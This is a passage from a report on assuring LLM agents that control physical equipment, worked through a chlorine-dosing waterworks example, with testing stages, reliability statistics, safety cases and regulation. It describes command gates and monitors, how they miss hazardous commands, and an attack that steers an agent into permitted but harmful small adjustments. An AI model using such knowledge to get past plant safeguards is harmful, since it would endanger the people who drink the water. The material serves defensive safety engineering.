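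Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the second stage always enforces the constraints it receives. The remaining failures therefore come from the first stage, where the LLM sometimes misses a constraint, for example by not recognising that a hammer can be a weapon. When the researchers stopped this LLM from reasoning step by step, the success rate of attacks in the office setting rose from 4.3% to 12.8%.

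RoboGuard also depends on the map. In one real test, the user told the robot to find a person and collide with them. The map was empty at first, so RoboGuard let the robot explore, and it added a constraint once the robot had found someone. If the camera had missed the person, RoboGuard would not have added the constraint. A separate laser scanner could still have stopped the robot, because a scanner doesn't need to recognise what is in the way.

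### Robots that turn images directly into movement

Some newer robots use a vision-language-action (VLA) model, which takes in camera images and an instruction and outputs movements. The model may not produce a written plan, in which case a checker like RoboGuard may have no plan to check. *SafeLoop* (2026) observes that most research on VLA models focuses more on completing tasks than on anticipating hazards or recovering from them.

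*Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, warns that when a robot's movements are monitored as they happen, it may collide with something while the monitor is still diagnosing the problem. One monitor it describes responds within 100 milliseconds and can send the robot back to an earlier position. At the speeds in the separation example, even that delay adds as much as 0.26 m to the separation distance.

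*ActFovea* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checks whether the camera images agree with the robot's joint sensors and recent commands. If the arm has moved but the picture hasn't changed, the picture is probably old. The software tries to correct the problem and, if it can't, switches to a limited safe-failure procedure. The method raised the share of completed tasks by 7.0 percentage points when the robot's actions drifted and by 9.8 points when the images arrived late. These figures measure task completion, so they are weak evidence of how many collisions the check would prevent.

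### Why a robot needs both kinds of check

Suppose a factory robot carries an open can of solvent to a welding bench. The solvent could catch fire, but a separation monitor would not stop the robot because it moves slowly and stays well away from everyone. If the robot instead brings the right part to the right bench but passes half a metre from a worker at full speed, a check on the task would find nothing wrong.

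Heydari Shahna and colleagues measured this difference in tests on the unloaded excavator. They tested each gate with 32 simulated transfers, some of which had forbidden targets, excessive speeds or paths through an area reserved for workers.

| What the gate checked | Moves to unauthorised targets | Breaches of speed or worker-area limits |
|---|---|---|
| Mission limits only | 0 | 16 |
| Physical limits only | 8 | 0 |
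| Both | 0 | 0 |

The two kinds of check also affect each other. If the model selects a heavier part, the robot may need more room to stop. If it selects a screwdriver, force limits that engineers measured with a padded gripper no longer apply. Engineers therefore have to set the robot's speed and separation distance for the heaviest and sharpest object the model may select, or have separate equipment identify the object before the arm moves.

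## What testing can show

Before the dosing agent writes its first setpoint, the plant's engineers need evidence of how often it would write a bad one. They can collect that evidence in stages, each giving the agent a little more contact with the plant. But the worst failures should be rare, so a short record without any is weak evidence of how often they would occur.

### Six stages of trial

Testing on recorded data is the least expensive way to start. Engineers give the agent last year's readings and compare its proposals with what the operators did. The data includes real faults, but the agent's proposals can't change later readings. If the agent proposes 2.4 mg/L when the operators kept 2 mg/L, the next reading still reflects 2 mg/L, so the engineers can judge single proposals but not a sequence of them.

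A simulator responds to the agent's commands, and it can produce faults that nobody would cause in a working plant, such as a blocked chlorine line that clears while the setpoint is 20 mg/L. Testing in a simulator can't reveal errors in the simulator's own model. If half of the real tank is stagnant but the simulated tank mixes fully, the agent can pass every test and still overdose the water.

In a hardware-in-the-loop test, the real PLC, command gate and network run against a simulated tank. This exposes faulty connections, such as a write to the wrong register or a bad setpoint that stays in force when the network fails. Errors in the tank model still affect the results.

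In shadow operation, the agent reads live data and proposes doses but has no route to the PLC. Engineers can see how it handles noisy sensors and real paperwork, but not how it reacts to the results of its own doses, because none of them takes effect.

That becomes visible under supervised action, when an operator approves each write. The approvals are poor evidence that the proposals were good, because of automation bias. Engineers can measure this bias by mixing in a few deliberately bad proposals that the gate will block even if the operator approves them.

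In the limited autonomy stage, the agent sends commands within its permission without anyone approving each one. This stage shows how the agent and the staff behave over months of routine operation. It can't show within a practical time that serious failures are rare enough.

The table gives possible conditions for the dosing plant, with invented thresholds. A proposal is hazardous if it would take the outlet concentration below 1 mg/L or above 4 mg/L.

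| Stage | Move on when | Go back when |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded data | No hazardous proposal in 300 past decisions, including every recorded fault | – |
| Simulator | No hazardous proposal in 3,000 different scenarios | The simulator can't reproduce a fault in the plant's records |
| Hardware in the loop | The dose returns to 2 mg/L within 3 minutes of each of 50 injected faults | Any injected fault leaves an unsafe setpoint in the PLC |
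| Shadow operation | No hazardous proposal in 3,000 (about 47 days), including one new chlorine delivery | One hazardous proposal |
| Supervised action | For 3 months, the outlet stays within 0.2 mg/L of the prediction after 95% of writes, and operators reject 9 in 10 planted proposals | One hazardous proposal from the agent |
| Limited autonomy | A clean year, before any wider limits | The gate blocks a hazardous command, or the SIS trips |

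If the agent proposes a hazardous action, the engineers should add the case to the simulator, correct the agent and restart the count at zero. The old count no longer applies because, as Littlewood and Strigini explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993), a fix can introduce a new fault, and only a long run without failure gives confidence that it hasn't.

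### What counts as a failure

ADMITBench, which Misra and colleagues published in August 2026, defines a bad proposal more broadly than a limit on the outlet does. The agent's answer becomes an action record containing the proposed action, the diagnosis, the evidence, the checks already made, the agent's authority and confidence, and how to reverse the action. Ordinary software then applies five hard checks, called gates, without using a language model as judge.

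| Gate | What it checks | A failure in the dosing plant |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | The record is complete and valid | The setpoint has no unit |
| T1 | The evidence is available, current and consistent with the plant's state | The outlet reading is an hour old |
| T2 | The agent understands the hazard well enough to justify the action, or hands the decision to a person | The agent raises the dose without considering a faulty analyser |
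| T3 | Authority and procedure allow the action | The agent asks for 3.5 mg/L when its permission ends at 3 |
| T4 | The predicted consequences are acceptable | The agent asks for 3 mg/L although the solution is 1.5 times as strong as normal |

One failed gate makes the action ineligible. ADMITBench also calculates a score, with weights of 0.15 for evidence, 0.15 for understanding the hazard, 0.20 for admissibility, 0.30 for consequences and 0.20 for usefulness. A weighted average alone would give 0.80 to an agent with no authority to act but full marks elsewhere, whereas under the gates that agent gets no score. Tier T5 ranks the eligible actions by usefulness, and T6 keeps an audit trail.

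An agent that finds the blocked chlorine line but asks for 20 mg/L fails at T3, while one that is unsure of the cause but calls an operator may pass. The plant profile, a set of files describing the plant and its rules, sets the time horizon for T4, so an agent can't pass by considering only the first 15 minutes of a slow overdose.

The first release of ADMITBench has two profiles, one for a cooled stirred-tank reactor and one for a distillation column. The same team wrote both, and all the cases are public, so a developer could tune a model to them. The paper reports no results for any model and lists such tests as a next step, so ADMITBench provides a way to test agents but no evidence yet about any of them.

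Misra and colleagues write that no score, verdict or simulation result amounts to safety certification, site acceptance or permission to deploy an autonomous controller. A verdict also depends on the profile being correct. If someone typed the dosing plant's upper limit as 40 mg/L instead of 4, a dose of 20 mg/L would pass T4.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose that every trial has the same probability p of a hazardous failure, and that the trials are independent and representative of real use. The chance that n trials all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 3/n, that chance is

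(1 − 3/n)ⁿ ≈ e⁻³ ≈ 0.05

A larger p would make a clean record even less likely, so n clean trials give a 95% upper bound of about 3/n. The 3,000 clean proposals in shadow operation therefore support a failure probability below 1 in 1,000. At 64 writes a day, that bound still allows a hazardous command about every 16 days on average. A single failure would raise the number of trials needed for the same claim to about 4,700.

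The rule also works for hours of operation. The lowest rate of hazardous failures that IEC lets a plant assume for ordinary control is 0.00001 an hour. Showing from operation alone that the agent's rate is below this takes 300,000 hours without one, or 34 years for one plant running day and night.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated how long it would take to test systems that may fail only once in a billion ten-hour missions. With 10,000 copies on test, the first failure would take about 114 years to appear. They also examined the common practice of fixing each bug and extrapolating the improvement. For six experimental programs, finding the last bug that had to be fixed would have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

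Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by asking how long a clean record is likely to continue. For an observer with no earlier opinion about the system, the chance of a further t hours without failure after t₀ clean hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If a system has run for some time without a failure, that evidence alone gives even odds that it will run for as long again without one. The trial at Yokkaichi ran for 35 days without a failure, which by itself would give even odds of 35 more.

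*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that the IEC 61508 standard highly recommends statistical testing for SIL 4 software while recognising that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate that way.

### Ways to shorten the wait

Several plants can pool their hours, so a hundred plants with the same agent would collect 300,000 hours in 125 days. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes how this could work for aircraft. Test flights need only justify flying a small fleet for six months, and those six months then help to justify a larger fleet. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) reports a formal version for autonomous vehicles, called confidence bootstrapping. But waterworks vary more than aircraft of one type, and a hundred copies of one agent share its faults.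 Even if each plant's agent issued only 0.00001 hazardous commands an hour, the hundred plants would together produce about nine a year.

Simulated time can run faster than real time. An agent that decides every 15 minutes makes 1.2 million decisions in 300,000 hours. If each decision takes 10 seconds to simulate, ten copies running in parallel could make them all in two weeks. Butler and Finelli conceded that very slow systems are an exception to their argument if tests can run much faster than the system does. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agree that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible. It remains uncertain whether the test equipment reproduces the real process accurately and whether the agent's decisions are judged correctly, and running more tests of the same kind doesn't settle either question.

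Engineers may also have good reason to trust a system before testing begins. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) applies conservative Bayesian inference to autonomous vehicles. This method combines a limited prior belief with the test record, and assumes the worst case consistent with that belief. Suppose the engineers start out 80% confident that the dosing agent's hazardous rate is at most a tenth of the target. Reaching 95% confidence in the target then takes about 20 clean years instead of 34. If they start out only 50% confident, it takes 37, so a prior belief that weak doesn't help. It's hard to see what would justify starting with 80% confidence for a new LLM agent.

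### Rare faults, repeated runs and attackers

All these calculations assume that the test resembles real use. If the chlorine line blocks once in five years, a six-month trial has about a 10% chance of including a blockage. Engineers can instead simulate blockages to estimate the probability of failure per blockage, then multiply it by the blockage rate. For example, 300 simulated blockages without a failure support a failure probability below 1% per blockage. At 0.2 blockages a year, that gives fewer than 0.002 hazardous failures a year from this cause.

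This works only for faults the engineers have thought of. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only roughly once every 5,000 years of execution.

Test runs are often not fully independent. If the 47 days of shadow operation fall in settled weather, the 3,000 proposals are close to one long test of the same conditions. Salako and Zhao (2022) note in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* that failures may cluster because a system stays for a while among inputs it handles badly, or because one failure corrupts its memory and causes the next. They find that assuming independence is sometimes harmless but can make a reliability claim too optimistic. In some cases, a perfect record supports less confidence than a record with a few failures, probably because an unbroken run of successes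 is also consistent with results that depend strongly on one another.

Repeated runs of the same test can make evidence look stronger than it is. *SiLR* (2026) tests a command gate for LLM agents in simulated energy systems. No attack succeeded in 60 runs, which gives a 95% interval of 0 to 6% for the attack success rate. But the 60 runs consist of four attack set-ups in three scenarios, repeated five times each. If repeats of the same combination always ended the same way, there would be only 12 independent trials, and the upper bound would be about 22%. The appropriate upper bound is probably between 6% and 22%. *AgentS4D* (2026), a benchmark for office agents, accounts for repeated runs by resampling whole tasks, each with all its runs, when it calculates its intervals.

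If an agent obeys 1 malicious message in 1,000, an attacker who can send it 3,000 varied messages has about a 95% chance of success. Testing the agent against a fixed set of attacks, such as the sessions in NRT-Bench, can expose a weakness, but a pass doesn't show how often the agent would fail against an attacker who adapts. Limiting how many messages an outsider can get to the agent may therefore be more useful than another round of attack tests.

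### When the evidence lapses

A test record applies only to the version of the agent that was tested. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) accepts test evidence for a reliability claim only if it comes from the same version of the software. It describes reusing test evidence across versions of a machine-learned component as probably infeasible, because such models are so hard to explain. The same caution should apply to prompt changes, since rewording an instruction can change an LLM's behaviour in cases nobody had in mind.

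Changes in operating conditions are easier to handle. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of an unchanged autonomous vehicle that has driven through a winter and is about to drive through a summer in the same city. If engineers are 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter, a thousand clean winter scenarios count for about as much as 120 clean summer ones, and further winter driving adds less and less. The paper leaves changes to the vehicle's software for future work.

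For the dosing plant, sensible rules might look like this:

| Change | Evidence about the agent | Evidence about the command gate |
|---|---|---|
| New model or prompt | Lapses | Exhaustive checks stand, but a miss rate from sampled commands lapses |
| New tool | Lapses | Stands for the old commands; new ones need their own tests |
| New season or water source | Counts in part, if conditions are no harder | Stands within the range that engineers tested |
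| New pump, tank or meter | Lapses | Lapses until engineers update the digital twin and repeat the checks |

When the agent's test evidence is no longer valid, the agent should lose write access until it has passed every stage again, starting with recorded data. The PLC can hold the dose in the meantime. If the agent uses a cloud-hosted model, the supplier might replace it without telling the plant. The contract should therefore fix the model version, and the proxy should log the version with every command and block writes if it changes.

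### Why the gate is easier to test than the agent

The dosing plant's risk calculation gave a rate of one overdose in 2,000 years. Testing that rate directly would take 6,000 years of operation without an overdose, but testing the three parts of the calculation would take much less time.

| Claim | Clean evidence for a 95% bound |
|---|---|
| The agent issues at most one hazardous command in two years | 6 years of operation |
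| The gate misses at most 1 hazardous command in 10 | 30 hazardous commands |
| The trip fails at most 1 time in 100 | 300 demands |

All three bounds hold together with at least 85% confidence. Testing the agent takes years because engineers have to wait for it to make mistakes, whereas they can send hazardous commands to the gate whenever they like. A plant can therefore accept a higher error rate from the agent if it shows that the gate is more reliable. If the agent is allowed 20 hazardous commands a year, 55 days without one are enough to support the claim that it stays within that limit. The gate must then miss at most 1 in 400 hazardous commands. Supporting that claim takes 1,200 test commands without a miss and a gate built to the safety standards.

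Engineers can test the simplest rules on every possible input instead of a sample. If setpoints run from 0 to 20 mg/L in steps of 0.1, there are 201 of them, and 40,401 pairs of current and requested values. At a millisecond each, checking the range and step limits for every pair takes about 40 seconds. Engineers can't list every possible input to an agent that reads free text. *SiLR* tests five gates on every unsafe single action in two simulated energy systems, 558 in one and 11,311 in the other. Only one gate blocked them all. Some of the others checked the total overload, or which lines were overloaded, and missed actions that concentrated the harm on one line.

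*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) gives another reason to keep one protection very simple. Multiplying the failure rates of two complex programs is not a safe way to estimate how often both will fail, because an input that defeats one is often hard for the other too. But a simple component may have no design faults, and whether it has any doesn't depend on which input arrives. If the complex program fails with probability p_A and the simple one is flawed with probability p_B, the probability that both fail is at most p_A × p_B.

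One example is the Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain. Its main protection system has about 100,000 lines of code and had to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. The hard-wired backup is simple enough that it could plausibly be perfect. In the dosing plant, the simple component could be a rule in the PLC that rejects any setpoint above 4 mg/L. If the gate misses 1 bad setpoint in 10 and the engineers see a 1% chance that the rule has a flaw, at most 1 bad setpoint in 1,000 gets through. The engineers would base that 1% on a precise specification, a proof that the code meets it, and tests that found no failures.

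The rule works perfectly only against bad setpoints and does nothing about a false flow reading. Littlewood and Rushby warn of the same gap and cite a 2008 Airbus accident in which software mishandled faulty sensor data and had no independent backup. A digital twin can also be wrong, as Rafy's tests with false line ratings showed.

Engineers also cannot easily test whether two protections fail independently. Butler and Finelli describe programs that each fail once in 10,000 hours but fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would most likely show no joint failure, and anyone who then assumed independence would rate the combined system as hundreds of times more reliable than it is.

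One of the attacks in *SiLR* exploits the fact that a gate can't make an agent act. It steers the agent towards tiny, permitted adjustments that never bring the system back to normal. A gate that checks only whether each command is safe would allow all of them.

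## The safety case, standards and law

Tests give the dosing plant's engineers a set of bounds, such as at most one missed command in ten. Someone still has to decide whether those bounds, together with the trip, the pump and the operators, justify letting the agent write setpoints. A safety case sets out the reasoning for that decision as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated place. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil and gas platforms after the Piper Alpha disaster of 1988, which killed 167 people.

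### A safety case for the dosing agent

The top claim is that the dosing agent is acceptably safe to adjust the dose between 1.5 and 3 mg/L at this plant. "This plant" means the tank, normal flow and staffing hours used so far, together with the command gate, the independent trip and the small pump. "Acceptably safe" means at most 0.0001 overdoses a year. The earlier estimate for this equipment, 0.000005, is within that limit. A second waterworks that bought the same agent would need its own case, because its tank might be smaller, which would leave less time to correct a mistake.

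Seven subclaims support the top claim. The table gives the evidence for each, one doubt that could defeat it, and the person who accepts the remaining risk.

| Subclaim | Evidence | Doubt | Who accepts the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hazards:** the engineers have found the important ways the agent could cause harm | HAZOP and STPA records, accidents at other waterworks | Nobody has measured how well the tank mixes | Process safety engineer |
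| **Permissions:** the agent can write only the dose setpoint, from 1.5 to 3 mg/L | Failed attempts to write anything else from the agent's computer | That computer has a second, forgotten route to the PLC | OT security manager |
| **Command gate:** it misses at most 1 hazardous command in 10 | 30 hazardous test commands without a miss | The gate's own digital twin decided which test commands were hazardous | Control engineer |
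| **Fallback:** the PLC returns the dose to 2 mg/L if the agent or network fails | 50 injected faults on the real PLC | The chlorine solution has weakened, so 2 mg/L is too low | Operations manager |
| **Trip:** it fails at most 1 time in 100 | Test records for the analyser, logic and valve | Staff calibrate both outlet analysers with the same faulty reference solution | Functional safety engineer |
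| **People:** an operator corrects low chlorine within 20 minutes of an alarm | Timed, unannounced drills on every shift | A real alarm comes among dozens of false ones | Operations manager |
| **Change control:** nobody changes the agent or plant without repeating the relevant tests | Signed change records, model version logged with each command | The supplier alters the model without renaming it | Plant manager |

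A doubt about one row can invalidate the calculation for the whole safety case. If a faulty reference solution made both analysers read a quarter too low, the trip would act at a reading of 3.2 mg/L, when the true concentration was already 4.27 mg/L. The gate would rely on the same incorrect readings. The engineers can remove this doubt cheaply by using a reference solution from a different supplier for each analyser.

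The estimate of 0.000005 a year also covers only overdoses. Suppose the chlorine solution has weakened to 60% of its assumed strength and the gate fails to detect it. The agent lowers the setpoint from 2 to 1.8, 1.6 and then 1.5 mg/L at 15-minute intervals, always within its permission. Chlorine at the outlet starts at 1.2 mg/L and falls below 1 mg/L about 47 minutes after the first write. The trip can't help because it can only stop the chlorine. An alarm at 1.1 mg/L, with readings a minute late, leaves an operator about 21 minutes to respond.

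The safety case therefore relies on the operators to deal with underdoses, so it needs timed drills as evidence and a separate target for that hazard. A simpler remedy would be to raise the agent's lower limit from 1.5 to 1.7 mg/L. The weakened solution would then still give 1.02 mg/L with nobody intervening, though the plant would save a little less chlorine.

The people in the last column must have the authority to refuse, and the plant manager accepts the risk of the whole system. The agent's supplier can provide evidence but can't accept the risk, because it controls neither the tank nor the staff. Most of the risk falls on the customers who drink the water, not on the signatories. Someone outside the project, such as the drinking-water regulator or an independent engineer, should therefore review the case before the agent gets write access.

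### Two methods from York, and the case against safety cases

Researchers at the University of York have published two step-by-step methods for building safety cases of this kind. One, AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), deals with a single learned component. Its six stages cover the component's role in the system, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage produces evidence and a template for the matching part of the safety argument.

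AMLAS suits a developer who trains a model for a known task, such as detecting pedestrians. A waterworks that rents a general LLM has no access to the training data and no say in the training, so it can't complete the AMLAS stages that cover them. It can still write safety requirements for the agent and test the agent against them.

SACE (Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments) covers the whole system in its surroundings and is the better starting point here. It begins with the operating context and the hazardous scenarios, then works through the safe operating concept, requirements, design, failures and verification. One of its eight stages deals with what happens when the system leaves the context it was designed for. In the dosing plant, one such case would be a flow below 750 m³/h, at which even the small pump can exceed the limit.

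The main objection to safety cases is that the people who write them set out to show that a system is safe, and people who look for supporting evidence tend to find it. Leveson, who developed STPA, has argued that this confirmation bias is built into the method and that engineers should instead try to show that the system is unsafe. The standard example is an RAF Nimrod that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board, although the aircraft had a recent safety case. In his official review in 2009, Charles Haddon-Cave found the safety case full of errors and blamed a general assumption that an aircraft with 30 years of service was safe anyway.

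An operator who has watched the dosing agent perform well for a year could easily make the same assumption. Recording a doubt against each claim is a partial remedy, and the computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby develop it in a method called Assurance 2.0. It works only if the doubts are serious. The plant could pay an independent engineer to look for ways past the protections, and require the project team to answer each finding with a test or a design change. A safety case written this way is worth having for an LLM agent because no standard yet offers a checklist that could replace it.

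### The December 2025 guidance

The closest thing to official advice on such agents is the guidance on AI in OT that CISA and its partner agencies published on 3 December 2025. It has four principles: understand AI, consider its use in the particular OT setting, establish governance and assurance, and embed oversight and failsafe practices. Under its disclaimer, the guidance is voluntary and does not change existing legal duties.

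Under the second principle, owners should first ask whether an established technology would meet the need. In the case of the dosing agent, a conventional controller that corrected the dose from the outlet reading could do much of the same work, and engineers know how to verify one. To justify an LLM, owners would have to show that it can do something a simple controller can't, such as use a laboratory report to explain a drifting measurement.

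The guidance also lists what buyers should demand from suppliers. The supplier should state where AI is embedded in its products and where the models run, and let the operator disable AI features. It should also tell customers when it discovers that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. Owners should set thresholds at which the process reverts to a non-AI system.

In the guidance's table of risks, under reliability, the agencies state that LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". They reason that AI may be too unreliable to make critical decisions independently and can present operators with plausible but false information. They do not define a safety decision, and they treat other uses differently. Recommendations from a passive system can go through the plant's existing change process. The agencies' advice to keep a human in the loop applies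 to AI that controls equipment, though the NSA's press release (2025) mentions only "critical decisions".

In practice, a decision can be treated as bounded optimisation if the plant would stay in its safe set even if the agent always chose the worst value it is allowed. Otherwise, it is a safety decision. With chlorine solution of normal strength, any setpoint from 1.5 to 3 mg/L passes this test. At 60% of normal strength, 1.5 mg/L fails, so something other than the agent has to detect the weak solution. Bypassing the trip, changing the 4 mg/L limit and releasing a tank of over-chlorinated water are safety decisions at any setpoint.

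An LLM's advice can also become a safety decision. An assistant that explains a turbine trip only helps the engineer interpret it, as long as the engineer checks the explanation against the control logic and the historian data. If the engineer restarts the turbine based on the explanation alone, the LLM has in effect made the decision to restart.

### Standards for AI in safety functions

CISA and its partners note that current international AI standards are mostly written for office computing, and that AI systems may not meet the safety standards that OT requires. The functional-safety standards also have a gap, because they were written for software whose intended behaviour can be specified in full.

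The second edition of IEC 61508, published in 2010, contains very little on AI. A table of design techniques in its part on software lists "artificial intelligence fault correction" as not recommended for SIL 2 to 4, the more demanding integrity levels, and gives no recommendation for or against it at SIL 1. The entry concerns AI that corrects faults, so it doesn't directly address a learned controller, and a developer may depart from the table with a justification. The rest of the standard is a harder obstacle because it calls for tracing each safety requirement through the design to a test, and nobody can do that for the billions of learned numbers in an LLM. A third edition has been in preparation for some years.

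ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469, covers three situations: AI inside a safety function, a conventional safety function around equipment that AI controls, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions. The dosing agent falls under the second. The trip is conventional and can meet IEC 61508, while the agent gets no credit for reducing risk. An LLM that decided when to close the chlorine valve would be inside the safety function and would need evidence that current methods can't supply.

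TR 5469 is a technical report. The certification company Nemko, on its page *ISO/IEC TR 5469*, describes it as informative guidance without mandatory requirements, so a supplier can follow it but can't claim compliance with it.

Its planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to add requirements. The project was registered in May 2024 and now has three parts, covering requirements, guidance and examples. The scope of the requirements part, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Requirements*, includes the same three situations. According to the British standards body BSI, the project will also cover how security threats can affect the safety of an AI system. The specification does not seem to have been published yet. Customers and regulators may be slow to demand it even after publication, because a technical specification ranks below a full international standard.

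### When EU law treats the agent as high-risk

The EU's AI Act bans some uses of AI and imposes its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. An industrial AI system can be high-risk if it is a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. It can also be high-risk if it is a product covered by listed EU product laws, or a safety component of one, and that product must undergo third-party assessment.

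Both rules depend on the term "safety component", which the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) redefined in July 2026. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety, or if its failure or malfunction endangers people or property. AI used solely for performance optimisation, convenience or other aspects unrelated to safety does not qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

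A bad setpoint from the dosing agent could leave the water poorly disinfected, even if the supplier describes the agent's purpose as saving chlorine, which sounds like optimisation. The supplier might reply that the gate, the trip and the operators would prevent harm. The regulation does not specify whether to assume those protections work when judging a failure. If they are disregarded, most agents with write access to disinfectant dosing are probably high-risk. Taking them into account could leave a well-protected plant outside the rules because its owner had already done much of what the rules require.

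The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) may settle this, but they are not yet final. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, an analysis of the draft by the Irish law firm McCann FitzGerald, calls the infrastructure rule a "narrow gateway" with several conditions, all of which a system must meet. The Commission's example is an AI system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre. That system has an obvious safety function, so the example does not help with the dosing agent. The guidelines are not binding in any case, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. A cautious supplier would treat the agent as high-risk.

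The duties resemble the contents of a good safety case. The supplier needs a risk management system, technical documentation, automatic logs, human oversight, and suitable accuracy and cybersecurity. The waterworks must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and keep its logs for at least six months. For water supply, the supplier carries out the conformity assessment itself, so the Act does not guarantee an independent check of the agent before it is used.

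The 2026 amendment postponed these duties because the supporting standards were late. *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (Legal 500, 2026) points out that the new dates are fixed, so another delay in the standards would not move them.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | Machinery Regulation |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for AI in water, gas, heating and electricity supply |
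| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in products, and matching rules for machinery |
| 2 August 2030 | Final deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

An agent in service before 2 December 2027 is exempt from the duties until its design changes significantly. The European Union applies this exemption to each type and model, so a supplier can keep selling an unchanged older design after the deadline. A town-run waterworks probably counts as a public authority, in which case its agent has to comply by August 2030 even if the design stays the same. The exemption gives suppliers a reason to avoid significant changes, including some that would make the agent safer.

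Machinery is now regulated separately under the Machinery Regulation, which replaces a 2006 directive and covers industrial robots among other products. It requires third-party assessment for safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning, and for machinery with such systems embedded in it to perform safety functions. A machine with self-evolving control must not act beyond its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at any time. A learned component that only chooses which part a robot picks up next would probably not require this assessment, while one that detects people and stops the arm could.

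The amendment removed machinery from most of the AI Act's direct requirements, to avoid applying two sets of rules to one machine. In exchange, the Commission must add equivalent AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery standards on AI exist, manufacturers may rely on standards written for the AI Act. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, from EUROGIP, a French body concerned with occupational risks, notes that no harmonised machinery standards on AI exist yet but that the essential safety requirements apply in full. From January 2027 to August 2028, a robot maker will therefore have binding safety requirements but few agreed ways to show that a learned component meets them.

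### Duties in the United States and Britain

US federal law appears to place no AI-specific duty on water or chemical sites, so an owner who connects an LLM to a chlorine pump has the same federal duties as one who connects a timer. Some states have gone further. Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025, for example, requires a risk management policy where certain AI systems control critical infrastructure.

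The Safe Drinking Water Act regulates the quality of the treated water. Under it, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limits the running annual average of chlorine to 4 mg/L, which happens to match the invented limit in the dosing plant. An hour at 7 mg/L would hardly change that average. A plant can therefore comply for years while its agent occasionally causes overdoses, so its compliance record is poor evidence for the safety case.

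Water systems that serve more than 3,300 people must assess the risks to their automated systems and prepare an emergency plan. Every five years, they must certify to EPA that they have reviewed both. An agent with write access to those automated systems belongs in the risk assessment. In March 2023, EPA told states to include cybersecurity in their routine inspections of water systems, but it withdrew the instruction that October after several states and two water associations challenged it in court.

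Chemical sites face stricter rules if they hold enough of a listed substance. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) process safety standard applies to sites with at least 1,500 pounds of chlorine, and EPA's risk management rule to those with at least 2,500 pounds. Both require hazard analysis, maintenance of safety equipment and control of changes. The dosing plant uses chlorine solution, which isn't on either list, so these rules would probably not cover it. A separate federal programme for the security of chemical sites lapsed in July 2023, when Congress did not renew it.

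British law is also general. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to protect workers and the public so far as is reasonably practicable, and the Health and Safety Executive applies that duty to AI as it does to any other equipment. In England and Wales, a company that supplies water unfit for human consumption commits an offence, but one defence is to show that it took all reasonable steps and exercised all due diligence. A careful safety case would support that defence, though one that recorded a serious doubt and left it unanswered could weaken it.

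Sites with large quantities of dangerous substances come under the Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015. For chlorine, the duties start at 10 tonnes, and from 25 tonnes the operator must send the authorities a safety report, which is much like a safety case. Companies that supply water to 200,000 people or more must take appropriate and proportionate measures to secure the networks they depend on. None of these laws has a specific rule for AI agents, but a British supplier that sells its agent in the EU must comply with the AI Act.

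### Managing a change of model

The most useful existing rule for AI agents may be the decades-old requirement for management of change, a written procedure for reviewing and approving any alteration to a process before it takes effect. OSHA requires it for changes to chemicals, technology, equipment and procedures. The exception is a "replacement in kind", which satisfies the original design specification, such as a new pump of the same type and size.

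The plant should treat every LLM update as a change, not a replacement in kind. The new version accepts the same text and calls the same tools, but that specification describes only the connection. Nobody has specified how the old version would respond to a blocked chlorine line, so nobody can confirm that the new version responds in the same way. The table applies OSHA's required review points to a model update.

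| Point in the review | Answer for a new model in the dosing plant |
|---|---|
| Technical basis | The supplier is withdrawing the old version |
| Effect on health and safety | Test evidence for the agent lapses; the trip and pump limit stay valid |
| Operating procedures | The new version words its requests differently, so operators need new examples |
| Time needed | Shadow operation from 1 March, supervised action from 17 April |
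| Authorisation | The plant manager signs after the engineers update the safety case |

OSHA also requires the employer to inform and train affected staff before the change takes effect. For the dosing agent, that should include night-shift operators, who may find that the last setpoint of the day was wrong.

A supplier may withdraw a model before its replacement is ready to act alone. The dosing plant requires about 47 days of shadow operation and three months of supervised action before a new model may do so. If the supplier gives 90 days' notice, the plant can't finish in time, even if the earlier tests take no time. For about seven weeks after the old version is withdrawn, an operator has to approve every write or the PLC has to hold the dose at 2 mg/L. The contract should therefore require the supplier to give at least six months' notice.

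An urgent security fix can't wait for the tests to finish. The plant can install it immediately and let the PLC control the dose until they are complete, with some extra chlorine use as the only drawback. A plant that couldn't operate without its agent would have to choose between running with a known security flaw and running an untested model.

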